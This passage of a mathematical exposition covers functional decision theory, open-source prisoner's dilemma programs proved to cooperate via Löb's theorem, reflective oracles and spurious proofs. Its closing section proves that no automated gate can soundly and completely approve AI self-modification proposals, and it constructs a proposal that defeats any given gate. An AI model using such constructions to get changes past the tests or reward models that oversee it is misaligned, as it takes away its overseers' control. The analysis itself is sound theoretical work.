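FDT takes one box. *Causal decision theory*, which counts only what an act causes, sets the variable for the physical act instead. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction, so the probability that the second box is full is the same for either choice, and taking both boxes always yields 1,000 more.

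Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference in the equation harmless because the agent can have a variable for the value of FDT(P, G, x) without knowing that value. They also cite Kleene's theorem, from the 1938 paper, by which data structures can be built that contain accurate representations of themselves.

The second reason concerns the length of the model P. P contains a variable whose name includes the text of P, so it seems that P must be longer than itself. We can avoid this by representing P and G with a program that generates their tables and arrows. By Kleene's theorem, this program can compute its own code and use that code in the variable's name. The model then contains a short description of itself instead of its full text.

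For each action, the procedure changes one variable, recalculates the others and records the expected payoff. It never calls FDT(P, G, x), so it halts as long as there are finitely many actions and each recalculation finishes. If we replaced the variable with such a call, the procedure would start itself again with the same inputs and never return. The self-reference therefore seems harmless, but this doesn't explain where the arrows in G come from.

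### Code, output and dependence

An agent can know its code without knowing its output. The recursion theorem gives e its complete text, but e has no short proof of what it will return. An agent that relies on if-then statements needs this ignorance, because otherwise its search could find statements that assign absurd payoffs to its actions.

FDT does not depend on it in the same way. An FDT agent that follows the reasoning above can be almost certain that it will take one box. The do operation still gives a payoff for taking both boxes, because it sets the variable to that action however improbable the agent thinks the action is. *Evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by treating it as news, instead conditions on the action, and ordinary conditional probability is undefined when the action has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore exclude such actions from its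 equation.

An agent that knows its own code may still not know what depends on its output. Even if it also knows a predictor's code, it may not know whether the two programs always agree, since no program can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. The recursion theorem gives the agent its own code to compare with other programs, but not the results of the comparison. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss two approaches: proof search, which derives the connections from the source code when it can, and graphs, which must already contain them.

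Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph as an input and say that finding it is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods that infer causal arrows from observations and experiments. If we change one variable and another changes with it, this is evidence of an arrow. We can't do the same with the output of a fixed program on a fixed input, because that output could not have been different. For example, two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, and we can't change the sum to see whether both displays change.

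Correlation alone does not settle the question either. Two calculators may both be pink by coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other's color. Yudkowsky and Soares want a graph with an arrow from the sum to each display, but none between the colors. They are not sure that Pearl's framework can represent all such dependencies.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, rather than if its actual function returned something else. This seems to avoid the impossible assumption, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem analyses the agent's actual function. The agent would have to imagine that the predictor's forecast changed to match the substitute, so it would again need to know what depends on its actual function. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because people can reason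 about the consequences of mathematical claims that may turn out to be false, and about how others predict their behaviour.

People can do this, which is some evidence that a method exists, but it doesn't show what the method is. The action the equation selects depends on the graph. If we delete the arrow from the FDT variable to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the same procedure takes both boxes, even though it still refers to itself.

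## Two programs that read each other's source code

In Newcomb's problem, only one side predicts the other. If two programs each receive the other's source code before choosing an action, both can do so. The usual example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's:

| | second player cooperates | second player defects |
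|---|---|---|
| **first player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **first player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If both players defect for this reason, they get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Now suppose two people each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's code as input. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither person could get a higher payoff by replacing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, but there can be others, because replacing one program may now change what the other does.

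### CliqueBot

The simplest program that can cooperate safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
CliqueBot(x):  me := the text of CliqueBot, computed by quining
               if x = me:  return C
               otherwise:  return D
```

CliqueBot is the self-recognizing agent from the section on quines, with C and D in place of 1 and 0. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. Anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot gets at most 0, because CliqueBot then defects. The two copies are therefore a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

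*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, reports that McAfee and Howard invented this program independently. McAfee defined it in the language of recursion theory in 1984, and Howard wrote it in BASIC in 1988. Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares texts. If someone renames a variable in one of the two copies, both programs defect, although their rules are otherwise the same. A population of slightly different CliqueBots would split into groups that defect against each other.

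We could give the program a list of texts to accept. Smullyan's theorem about two programs even lets us write two different programs, r and s, that each cooperate with both r and s and with nothing else. But the programmers would have to agree on both texts in advance. LaVictoire and colleagues wanted programs that can work out for themselves which others to cooperate with.

### Programs that run each other

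A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result. If a and b are two programs of this kind, then

φ_a(b) ≃ φ_b(a) and φ_b(a) ≃ φ_a(b).

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these equations, but neither program ever returns an action. Running a on b simulates b on a, which simulates a on b again, so the run never finishes, for the same reason that a program that runs its own code never finishes.

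Random choices can end this regress. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes programs that, with some small probability, act without simulating anything. For example, a program could cooperate immediately 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that is on average 100 programs long. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. A small drawback is that the program also cooperates 1 per cent of the time with an opponent that always defects.

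### DupocBot

DupocBot looks for a proof about its opponent instead of running it. The name, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", comes from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The program has a *proof budget* k, the length of the longest proof it will consider:

```
DupocBot(x):  me := the text of DupocBot, computed by quining
              for each text p of at most k characters:
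                  if p proves "program x returns C on input me":  return C
              return D
```

The search is finite, so DupocBot always returns an action. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, so it is unexploitable as long as the proof system proves only true statements. It therefore defects against a program that always defects. If a program always cooperates, this is easy to prove, so DupocBot cooperates with it once k is large enough.

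It is harder to predict what two copies of DupocBot do. Each returns C only if it finds a proof that the other returns C, so such a proof would seem to need a proof inside a proof, without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

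In fact, the two programs cooperate if k is large enough. The argument is easiest to follow without the limit on proof length. Let A be the statement "the first program cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second program cooperates with the first". The code of the two programs gives a pair of equations:

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

As with Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, these equations allow two possibilities. Either both statements are provable and true, or both are unprovable and false. Löb's theorem rules out the second:

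| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A and B | step 3 and Löb's theorem |

Since A and B have proofs, each program finds the one it is looking for and cooperates. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues give this argument in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and credit Slepnev with the first proof of the result, in an unpublished 2012 draft. They call the version without a limit FairBot. An ordinary program could not follow FairBot's rule in every game, because it would search forever against an opponent that always defects.

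### Fitting the proof into the budget

For DupocBot, it is not enough that a proof exists. It must also have at most k characters, even though it is about a program that searches through all texts of that length. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation. Let □_k P mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose that PA proves

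□_k P(k) → P(k)

for all k above some number. Then P(k) has a proof of at most k characters whenever k is large enough.

If the statement "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy" has a proof within the budget, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates. This implication can be proved in PA from DupocBot's code, so the condition of the bounded version of Löb's theorem holds. The theorem then implies that the proof exists for large k, so both copies cooperate.

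The proof can be this short because it refers to k only as a number and does not go through the search step by step. Like the limit N in the previous section, k has few digits compared with the budget.

If the two programs have different texts, a proof of "A and B" needs a few extra lines to become a proof of A, so we must leave room for those lines. Critch and colleagues do this for a similar pair of programs by applying the theorem to proofs of at most k/2 characters.

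Nobody has calculated how large k must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Going through all texts in alphabetical order would also take far too long. But Critch and colleagues point out that the argument does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second.

### Which programs DupocBot cooperates with

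Two copies of DupocBot with large budgets form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and neither could get more by switching to another program, because DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs that have different texts, including versions of itself in other programming languages. Critch also covers pairs with different budgets. The two programs do not need the same axioms. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot adds the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA and another adds "PA is inconsistent". They still cooperate, because both theories prove everything PA proves. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* extends the result to groups of programs, and uses a lemma by James Payor to cut the proofs to about a third of their length.

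However, DupocBot defects if it cannot prove within its budget that its opponent will cooperate, even when the opponent would have cooperated. An opponent with badly organized code may therefore get 0 or less. DupocBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

To avoid this loss, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a stronger theory than PA. FairBot, for example, defects against a defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, but proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent. With this assumption as an extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs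 that always cooperate.

### CupodBot

CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is DupocBot with C and D exchanged:

```
CupodBot(x):  me := the text of CupodBot, computed by quining
              for each text p of at most k characters:
                  if p proves "program x returns D on input me":  return D
              return C
```

If CupodBot can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

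For large k, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. Many readers expect them to cooperate more easily than two copies of DupocBot, because CupodBot seems more cooperative. It needs a proof of defection before it defects, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The proof that the two copies defect is the same as before with C and D exchanged. If there is a short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot finds it and defects, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

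To compare the two programs, imagine that each search succeeded exactly when the statement it was looking for was true. Let a and b be the actions of the two players. DupocBot's rule would then be "a = C if and only if b = C", and CupodBot's would be "a = D if and only if b = D". With only two actions, both rules reduce to a = b. In self-play, the programs we have looked at here therefore all face the same equation, which mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy:

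| Program | Result in self-play |
|---|---|
| runs its opponent and copies the result | never returns |
| does the same, but cooperates immediately 1 per cent of the time | both cooperate |
| DupocBot with a large budget | both cooperate |
| CupodBot with a large budget | both defect |

The equation does not determine which of these results we will get, so we have to look at the code. DupocBot needs a proof to cooperate, and CupodBot needs one to defect. Löb's theorem supplies the proof in each case. Barasz and colleagues object that an earlier approach, which looked only for solutions to such equations, is not an algorithm, because there are often several solutions or none.

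Critch and colleagues compare CupodBot to institutions that cooperate only because they do not understand each other well enough to predict defection. If such institutions opened their records to each other, each might expect the other to defect, and so defect itself.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This would follow if the two programs, which are mirror images, had to take opposite actions, because DupocBot is unexploitable and so cannot be the one that cooperates. But they explained that the symmetry does not guarantee opposite actions, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. For example, if C stands for 0 and D for 1, a proof that a program returns 0 could be shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image returns 1.

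In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system in which C and D are interchangeable. The system is PA with two extra symbols for the actions and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

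If we exchange C and D throughout a proof in this system, we get another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of PA do not mention the two actions and the extra axiom treats them alike. Duclaux and colleagues refer to each program by an expression that contains the symbols for the actions, rather than by the usual code number, which does not change when we exchange the symbols. Exchanging C and D in the expression for DupocBot gives the expression for CupodBot.

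In the game between the two programs,

- DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot.
- CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.

Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, and likewise each statement. If one statement has a proof of at most k symbols, so does the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, and the programs take their default actions. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This holds for every budget k.

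Each program searched for a proof of a true statement, since CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. The proof system can prove both statements by following the two searches to the end, but those proofs are longer than k symbols. The actions differ, so a = b does not hold. That equation relies on the assumption that a search finds every true statement, and here each search misses one.

### The Lean formalization

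Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of the lines establish a bounded version of D3, the condition in Löb's theorem that was also the hardest to prove without bounds. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof of length n can be verified inside the system by a proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for DupocBot to cooperate with its copy.

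Instead of quining, the programs in the Lean version use two terms built into their language, `.self` and `.opp`, which stand for the two programs in the current game. This resembles the constant `*` in the language that Jones describes, which gave a program its own text. The proof of the bounded Löb theorem still requires the diagonal lemma.

The formalization also corrects an error about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had claimed, as an easy example, that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large budget, it defects against every program. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its "if" part is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A short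 proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it defects, whatever the opponent does.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated the program equilibria for a set of eight programs: DupocBot, CupodBot, two programs that always take the same action, and four that run their opponent against simple test programs. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but in other equilibria both players always cooperate. In all of these cooperative equilibria, each player submits DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9.

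They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs, one that defects only against DupocBot and one that defects only against CupodBot, the share of populations that ended in full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. The results depend on which programs are in the set and on an assumption about some games whose outcome is unknown.

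### Proving that a search fails

In the games with unknown outcomes, one program has to prove that another program's search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will, which requires a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate, and otherwise only CupodTrollBot does.

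Proving that a search fails is harder than proving that it succeeds, because it requires ruling out every possible proof instead of finding one. This includes any short proof of a contradiction, since a contradiction would allow the system to prove anything. For any number n, the system can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols by checking all the candidates. Whether it can do so with a proof of about n symbols is an open question. If DupocBot could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, the answer would be yes.

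Duclaux and colleagues studied 78 pairings of twelve programs and determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on questions of this kind. The same difficulty affects PrudentBot when its proofs have a limited length. Without a limit, it can use a stronger theory for its second proof, but a program with a budget can only be given a larger budget. It is therefore unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy when both have the same budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search fails cannot always fit within the budget of that search. Their example is AntiBot, a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself.

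## Programs built to contradict predictions about themselves

In its simplest form, a predictor is a program P that takes the code of an agent and returns a forecast of the agent's action, 0 or 1. Suppose that P gives an answer for every code. By Kleene's theorem, there is an agent e with

φ_e(y) = 1 − P(e) for every y.

If a program P predicts one of two actions for every agent's code, an agent can be built that computes its own code, runs P on it and takes the other action. Since P always answers, this agent always acts, and P is wrong about it. So no program can give an answer for every agent's code and be right about all the agents that act.

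P can avoid errors if it is allowed to run forever on some codes. For example, P can run the agent and report the agent's output, which is right whenever P answers. The agent e that contradicts this P waits for its own output, like the program built from the action-reversing transformation R, so P never answers and e never acts. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes the halting problem in these terms. If a predictor makes only forecasts that it has proved, an agent of this kind cannot make the predictor err but can prevent it from making a forecast.

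The agent e is unpredictable only for P. Anyone else can run e and see what it does, so a second predictor can be right about e, although some other agent will contradict the second predictor. The agent also needs more computing time than the predictor. If all agents have to act within 1,000 steps, a predictor can run each of them for 1,000 steps and be right every time. No agent can finish running this predictor within its own 1,000 steps.

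In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ, so each wants to predict the other's choice. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two deterministic programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If both could predict their opponent, the first would match the second's choice and the second would avoid the first's, which is impossible. Giving them an oracle that determines whether any ordinary program halts doesn't help, because the players would then be programs that consult an oracle, and the oracle doesn't cover those.

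Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a predictor that answers questions about probabilities, sometimes at random. A *reflective oracle* O takes a number p and a program M, which may toss coins and consult O. It must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. Suppose M asks O about itself with p = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. If M returned 1 with probability above 1/2, O would always answer 1, so M would never return 1. If the probability were below 1/2, O would always answer 0, so M would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, the fixed point of the function that maps x to 1 − x, and O must answer 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. Players that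 use it to maximize their expected payoff reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, this means that each plays heads half the time. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs one that a program can approximate, with guesses that converge on the right answers but don't show how close they are. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), extends this to programs with more than two possible outputs.

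### Worlds that penalize a decision procedure

A world program can use the diagonal construction against any deterministic agent that always acts. The world program runs a copy of the agent and rewards only players that act differently from the copy. The agent never gets the reward, but a program that returns some other action always does.

A milder case is Vanessa Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem, the example from *Identity and quining in UDT* in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent, whoever is choosing. The possible payoffs are:

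| | simulated UDT agent takes only box 2 | simulated UDT agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **player takes only box 2** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **player takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most players choose only the row, because the column is already fixed. A UDT player's choice determines both, so it takes the $1,000,000 rather than the $1,000, and a program that always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000.

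Readers disagreed about whether this counts against UDT. One argued that any decision program can be penalized this way, so we cannot demand one that never loses. Another imagined a world where a proton beam destroys any machine running a given algorithm before it can act. Kosoy replied that this was a different kind of problem, because the outcome depends directly on the algorithm. In a *decision-determined* problem, the outcome depends only on the algorithm's decisions. No theory can do best in every problem, but one might do best in all the decision-determined ones.

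Benson-Tilsen states a similar condition for world programs, that any two agents that return the same action get the same payoff. The proton-beam world violates this condition because the machine it destroys might have acted like one that it spares. The anti-Newcomb problem satisfies it because the UDT agent's choice fixes the column, and all players in the same row then get the same amount. But since the column is the output of UDT, a player that runs UDT cannot hold the column fixed while it compares the rows. The condition therefore excludes the proton-beam world but does not settle the dispute about the boxes.

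Kosoy also asked what the correct decision theory, whatever it may be, would do if the predictor simulated that theory. Kosoy called it XDT and expected it to take both boxes and get $1,000. Kosoy reasoned from the position of a programmer about to build the player. The contents of box 2 depend on what XDT would do, regardless of which program the programmer builds. If XDT takes both boxes, box 2 is empty and no other program would get more than $1,000, so the programmer has no reason to prefer another one. A reader objected that XDT could take one box and get the million.

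The two sides meant different things by "correct". For Kosoy, an algorithm is correct if no other would have served the programmer better. Taking one box fails this test, because a program that takes both would then get $1,001,000. Taking both boxes passes, but only because it lowers what any program can get, and it leaves XDT with $999,000 less than if it had taken one. This seems a good reason to doubt the test.

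A program can also respond to such problems by choosing at random. In a version that Kosoy calls the "diagonal" problem, the predictor runs XDT and penalizes the player for making the same choice. If XDT is deterministic, it incurs the penalty every time, while other programs can avoid the penalty. If XDT chooses among n options with equal probability, every player matches the simulation with probability 1/n, so no other program has an advantage.

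This reply fails when the payoffs depend on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the predictor calculates how likely XDT is to take each of ten boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, breaking ties in favor of the lowest number. The least likely box has a probability of at most 1/10, so XDT wins at most one time in ten. If XDT gives every box the same probability, the money is in box 1, and any other program can take box 1 and win every time.

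A reader, V_V, objected that a world can penalize any particular set of probabilities. Kosoy's hardest case was a predictor that measures the probabilities used by both the player and XDT and penalizes a close match. Kosoy suggested giving the player and its copies a random password that the predictor cannot read. The player can let the password determine which probabilities it uses, so a simulated XDT without that password will usually use different ones. One reader complained that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy answered that a theory with such passwords still has to solve Newcomb's problem. The password would not help with the ten boxes, though, because there the predictor needs only XDT's probabilities averaged over all passwords.

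One can build such a problem around any theory, so the anti-Newcomb problem alone gives no reason to prefer another theory to UDT. Such problems matter more if one kind of agent is common. In the comments, Dai described a universe where most agents follow UDT and cooperate with strangers in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Human designers, who do not yet follow UDT, might then do better by building an agent that defects.

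### The choice between $5 and $10

An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions can also mislead itself. The proof-searching agent described earlier keeps the highest payoff it finds, but one that keeps the *first* payoff it can prove for each action may choose wrongly even when the choice is trivial.

Suppose that the world pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. If the agent has a proof that it takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0" is also provable, because its "if" part is false. An agent that finds this statement first will compare 5 with 0 and take the $5, which makes the original proof correct. Löb's theorem can turn this possibility into a certainty. Let F be the statement "the agent takes the $5". Slightly rearranged, Benson-Tilsen's derivation is:

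| Step | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F → the payoff is 5 | the world program |
| 2 | the agent finds the proof of step 1 | search order |
| 3 | □F → □(the agent does not take the $10) | it takes only one |
| 4 | □F → □(if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0) | false "if" part |
| 5 | □F → the agent keeps 0 as the payoff for the $10 | search order |
| 6 | □F → F | steps 2 and 5, since 5 is more than 0 |
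| 7 | F | Löb's theorem |

PA proves only true statements about the agent, so the agent takes the $5. A *spurious* proof, like the one in step 4, is logically valid but contains no information about what the action would lead to.

Steps 2 and 5 require that certain proofs exist and that PA can establish the order in which the agent looks for them. In particular, PA must be able to prove that the agent would find a proof of payoff 0 for the $10 before a proof of any other payoff. If the steps worked for every search order, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

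Benson-Tilsen worked out how the order of checking payoffs affects agents with an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one that PA proves the action yields. The payoff it keeps is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the agent keeps a false payoff, PA proves two different payoffs for the action, so it proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list. In our example, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first number on its list for the $10 is below both 5 and the first number on its list for the $5. For instance, it takes the $5 when the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5.

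In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the proofs come from a separate program Q. The world pays 5 if the agent returns action 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent checks the proof it receives from Q. If the proof is valid and establishes that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it tries to solve the problem in some other way. Let X be the statement:

If the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it returns anything else, the payoff is at most 5.

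Q searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then hands it to the agent. So if X has a proof, the agent returns 1 and gets 5. Both parts of X are then true, the second because its "if" part is false. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The search succeeds, and the agent gets 5 when it could have gotten 10. The example needs Q because a fixed proof cannot contain a statement that quotes the whole proof. Q and X can refer to each other by quining.

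Q can mislead the agent even if nobody designed it to. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A non-spurious proof that the other action is better must include this calculation, while the spurious proof can leave it out and stay short. A search that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action.

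### The diagonal step

Slepnev and Nesov protect the agent with an extra first step. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent works roughly as follows:

```
agent:  for each action a:
            if PA proves "the agent does not return a":  return a
        for each action a:
            find a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent returns a, the payoff is u"
        return the action with the highest u
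```

The first loop is the *diagonal step*, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had earlier stated the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity."

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 pays 0. PA also proves that taking it pays 10, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The diagonal step would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false, which cannot happen if PA proves only true statements. The agent therefore never acts on the diagonal step, but because the step is there, PA proves only the real payoff for each action, and the agent takes the $10. The same argument gives the right payoffs in Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes only the second box. In general, if PA proves that an action is best, the agent takes it.

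The argument must assume that PA's theorems are true, not just that PA is consistent. Because the agent consults an oracle, PA can't verify its run step by step, so PA could be consistent and still prove something false about what the agent does. As with the earlier proof-searching agent, PA can't carry out the argument itself. If it could, it would prove which action the agent takes, and the diagonal step would make that theorem false.

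For the agents with lists, Benson-Tilsen proves that the only lists that guarantee the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, start with the highest possible payoff for every action. If PA then proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would assign that action the highest payoff and choose it, just as the diagonal step would make it do. Our earlier proof-searching agent has the same protection, because it keeps the highest payoff it can prove.

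An ordinary program has no oracle, so Nesov also describes a *finite* diagonal step, which searches for a limited time and contradicts any prediction of the agent's action that it finds. Suppose the honest proofs of the two payoffs have length at most L. If there were also a spurious proof of length at most L, combining it with an honest one would give a proof, only a little longer than 2L, that the agent does not take the action in question. The diagonal step must therefore cover proofs of that length. It then rules out spurious proofs of length up to L, and the agent can safely search that far for payoffs.

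A programmer has to know L to set this limit, which raises the same problem as the limit N of the earlier agent. A reader of Nesov's post also pointed out that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the honest proofs, and for some agents no limit may be high enough. This problem does not arise in the choice between $5 and $10, because the honest proofs there don't depend on how the agent works.

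The diagonal step prevents the agent from proving "I cooperate", but it can still prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is what it needs in a prisoner's dilemma. Nesov suggests extending the idea to predictions about other programs. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has so little computing power that the agent can simulate it. Knowing the forecast, the agent would take both boxes, so the predictor forecasts this and leaves box 2 empty. Nesov proposes that the predictor forecast one-boxing only if it can prove it, and that the agent take both boxes if a short search proves that the predictor has forecast one-boxing. The search then cannot succeed, because if it did, the agent would take both boxes and the forecast would be wrong. This might keep the agent simple enough for the predictor to analyse, but Nesov leaves open whether the agent would take one box.

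Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal step unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the step. The step is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities, because they have trouble considering actions to which they assign probability zero. Requiring the agent to take any such action immediately may only make the probability infinitesimal instead of zero.

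### The cost of certifying a failed search

AntiBot, the example that Duclaux and colleagues give of a failed search that is hard to certify, is little more than a finite diagonal step. When it plays against itself, it works as follows:

```
AntiBot:  if a proof of at most k symbols shows "AntiBot defects against itself":  return C
          otherwise:  return D
```

If there were a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The proof system can prove that AntiBot defects by checking every text of at most k symbols, but any such proof must be longer than k symbols.

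No one knows how much longer such proofs must be in general. The undecided games in the previous section depend on whether a proof of about n symbols can show that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Friedman in 1979 and Pudlák in 1986 found only that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. An agent with a finite diagonal step faces the same difficulty, because to predict its own action it would normally have to prove that the step finds nothing, and that proof may not fit within the step's limit.

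### A general approver of program updates

The argument against universal predictors also applies to programs that review changes to other programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider AI agents that propose new versions of themselves, and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, that approves or rejects each proposal. Their model makes the following assumptions:

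- An agent is a program p with a score J(p), which need not be computable. In the main example, J(p) is 1 if p returns 1 on input 0, and J(p) is 0 if p returns anything else or runs forever.
- The gate V is a program that always halts. V(p,q) is 1 if the gate approves replacing p with q, and 0 if it rejects the change.
- The gate is *sound* if it approves only improvements, where J(q) > J(p), and *complete* if it approves all of them.

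The first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that returns 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that computes V(p,q), then returns 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate approves q, it has approved a program that is no improvement on p, so it is not sound. If it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete. The gate V plays the role of the predictor P, because approving q amounts to predicting that q will return 1.

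Moser and colleagues do not claim that the technique is new. They note that the theorem is close to Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have that property or none do. But their proof also constructs the proposal that defeats a given gate. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, not on its text, as long as some program scores higher than another.

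The second theorem concerns an easier task. A search program receives the code of a program that lists proposals, and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any, rather than judge every proposal. It must always halt, either returning a proposal from the list or reporting that it found no improvement. This is impossible too. Kleene's theorem gives a list whose first item, q, runs the search program on that same list, and whose other items are all p itself. If the search returns q, then q returns 0, so the search has returned something that is not an improvement. Otherwise, q returns 1 and is an improvement that the search missed.

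No gate that tosses coins can both always halt and err with probability at most 1/3. If one existed, a deterministic program could go through all its possible coin tosses, calculate the probability of approval and approve when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but a proposal that defeats the gate still exists. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a person, because such a gate is not a program.

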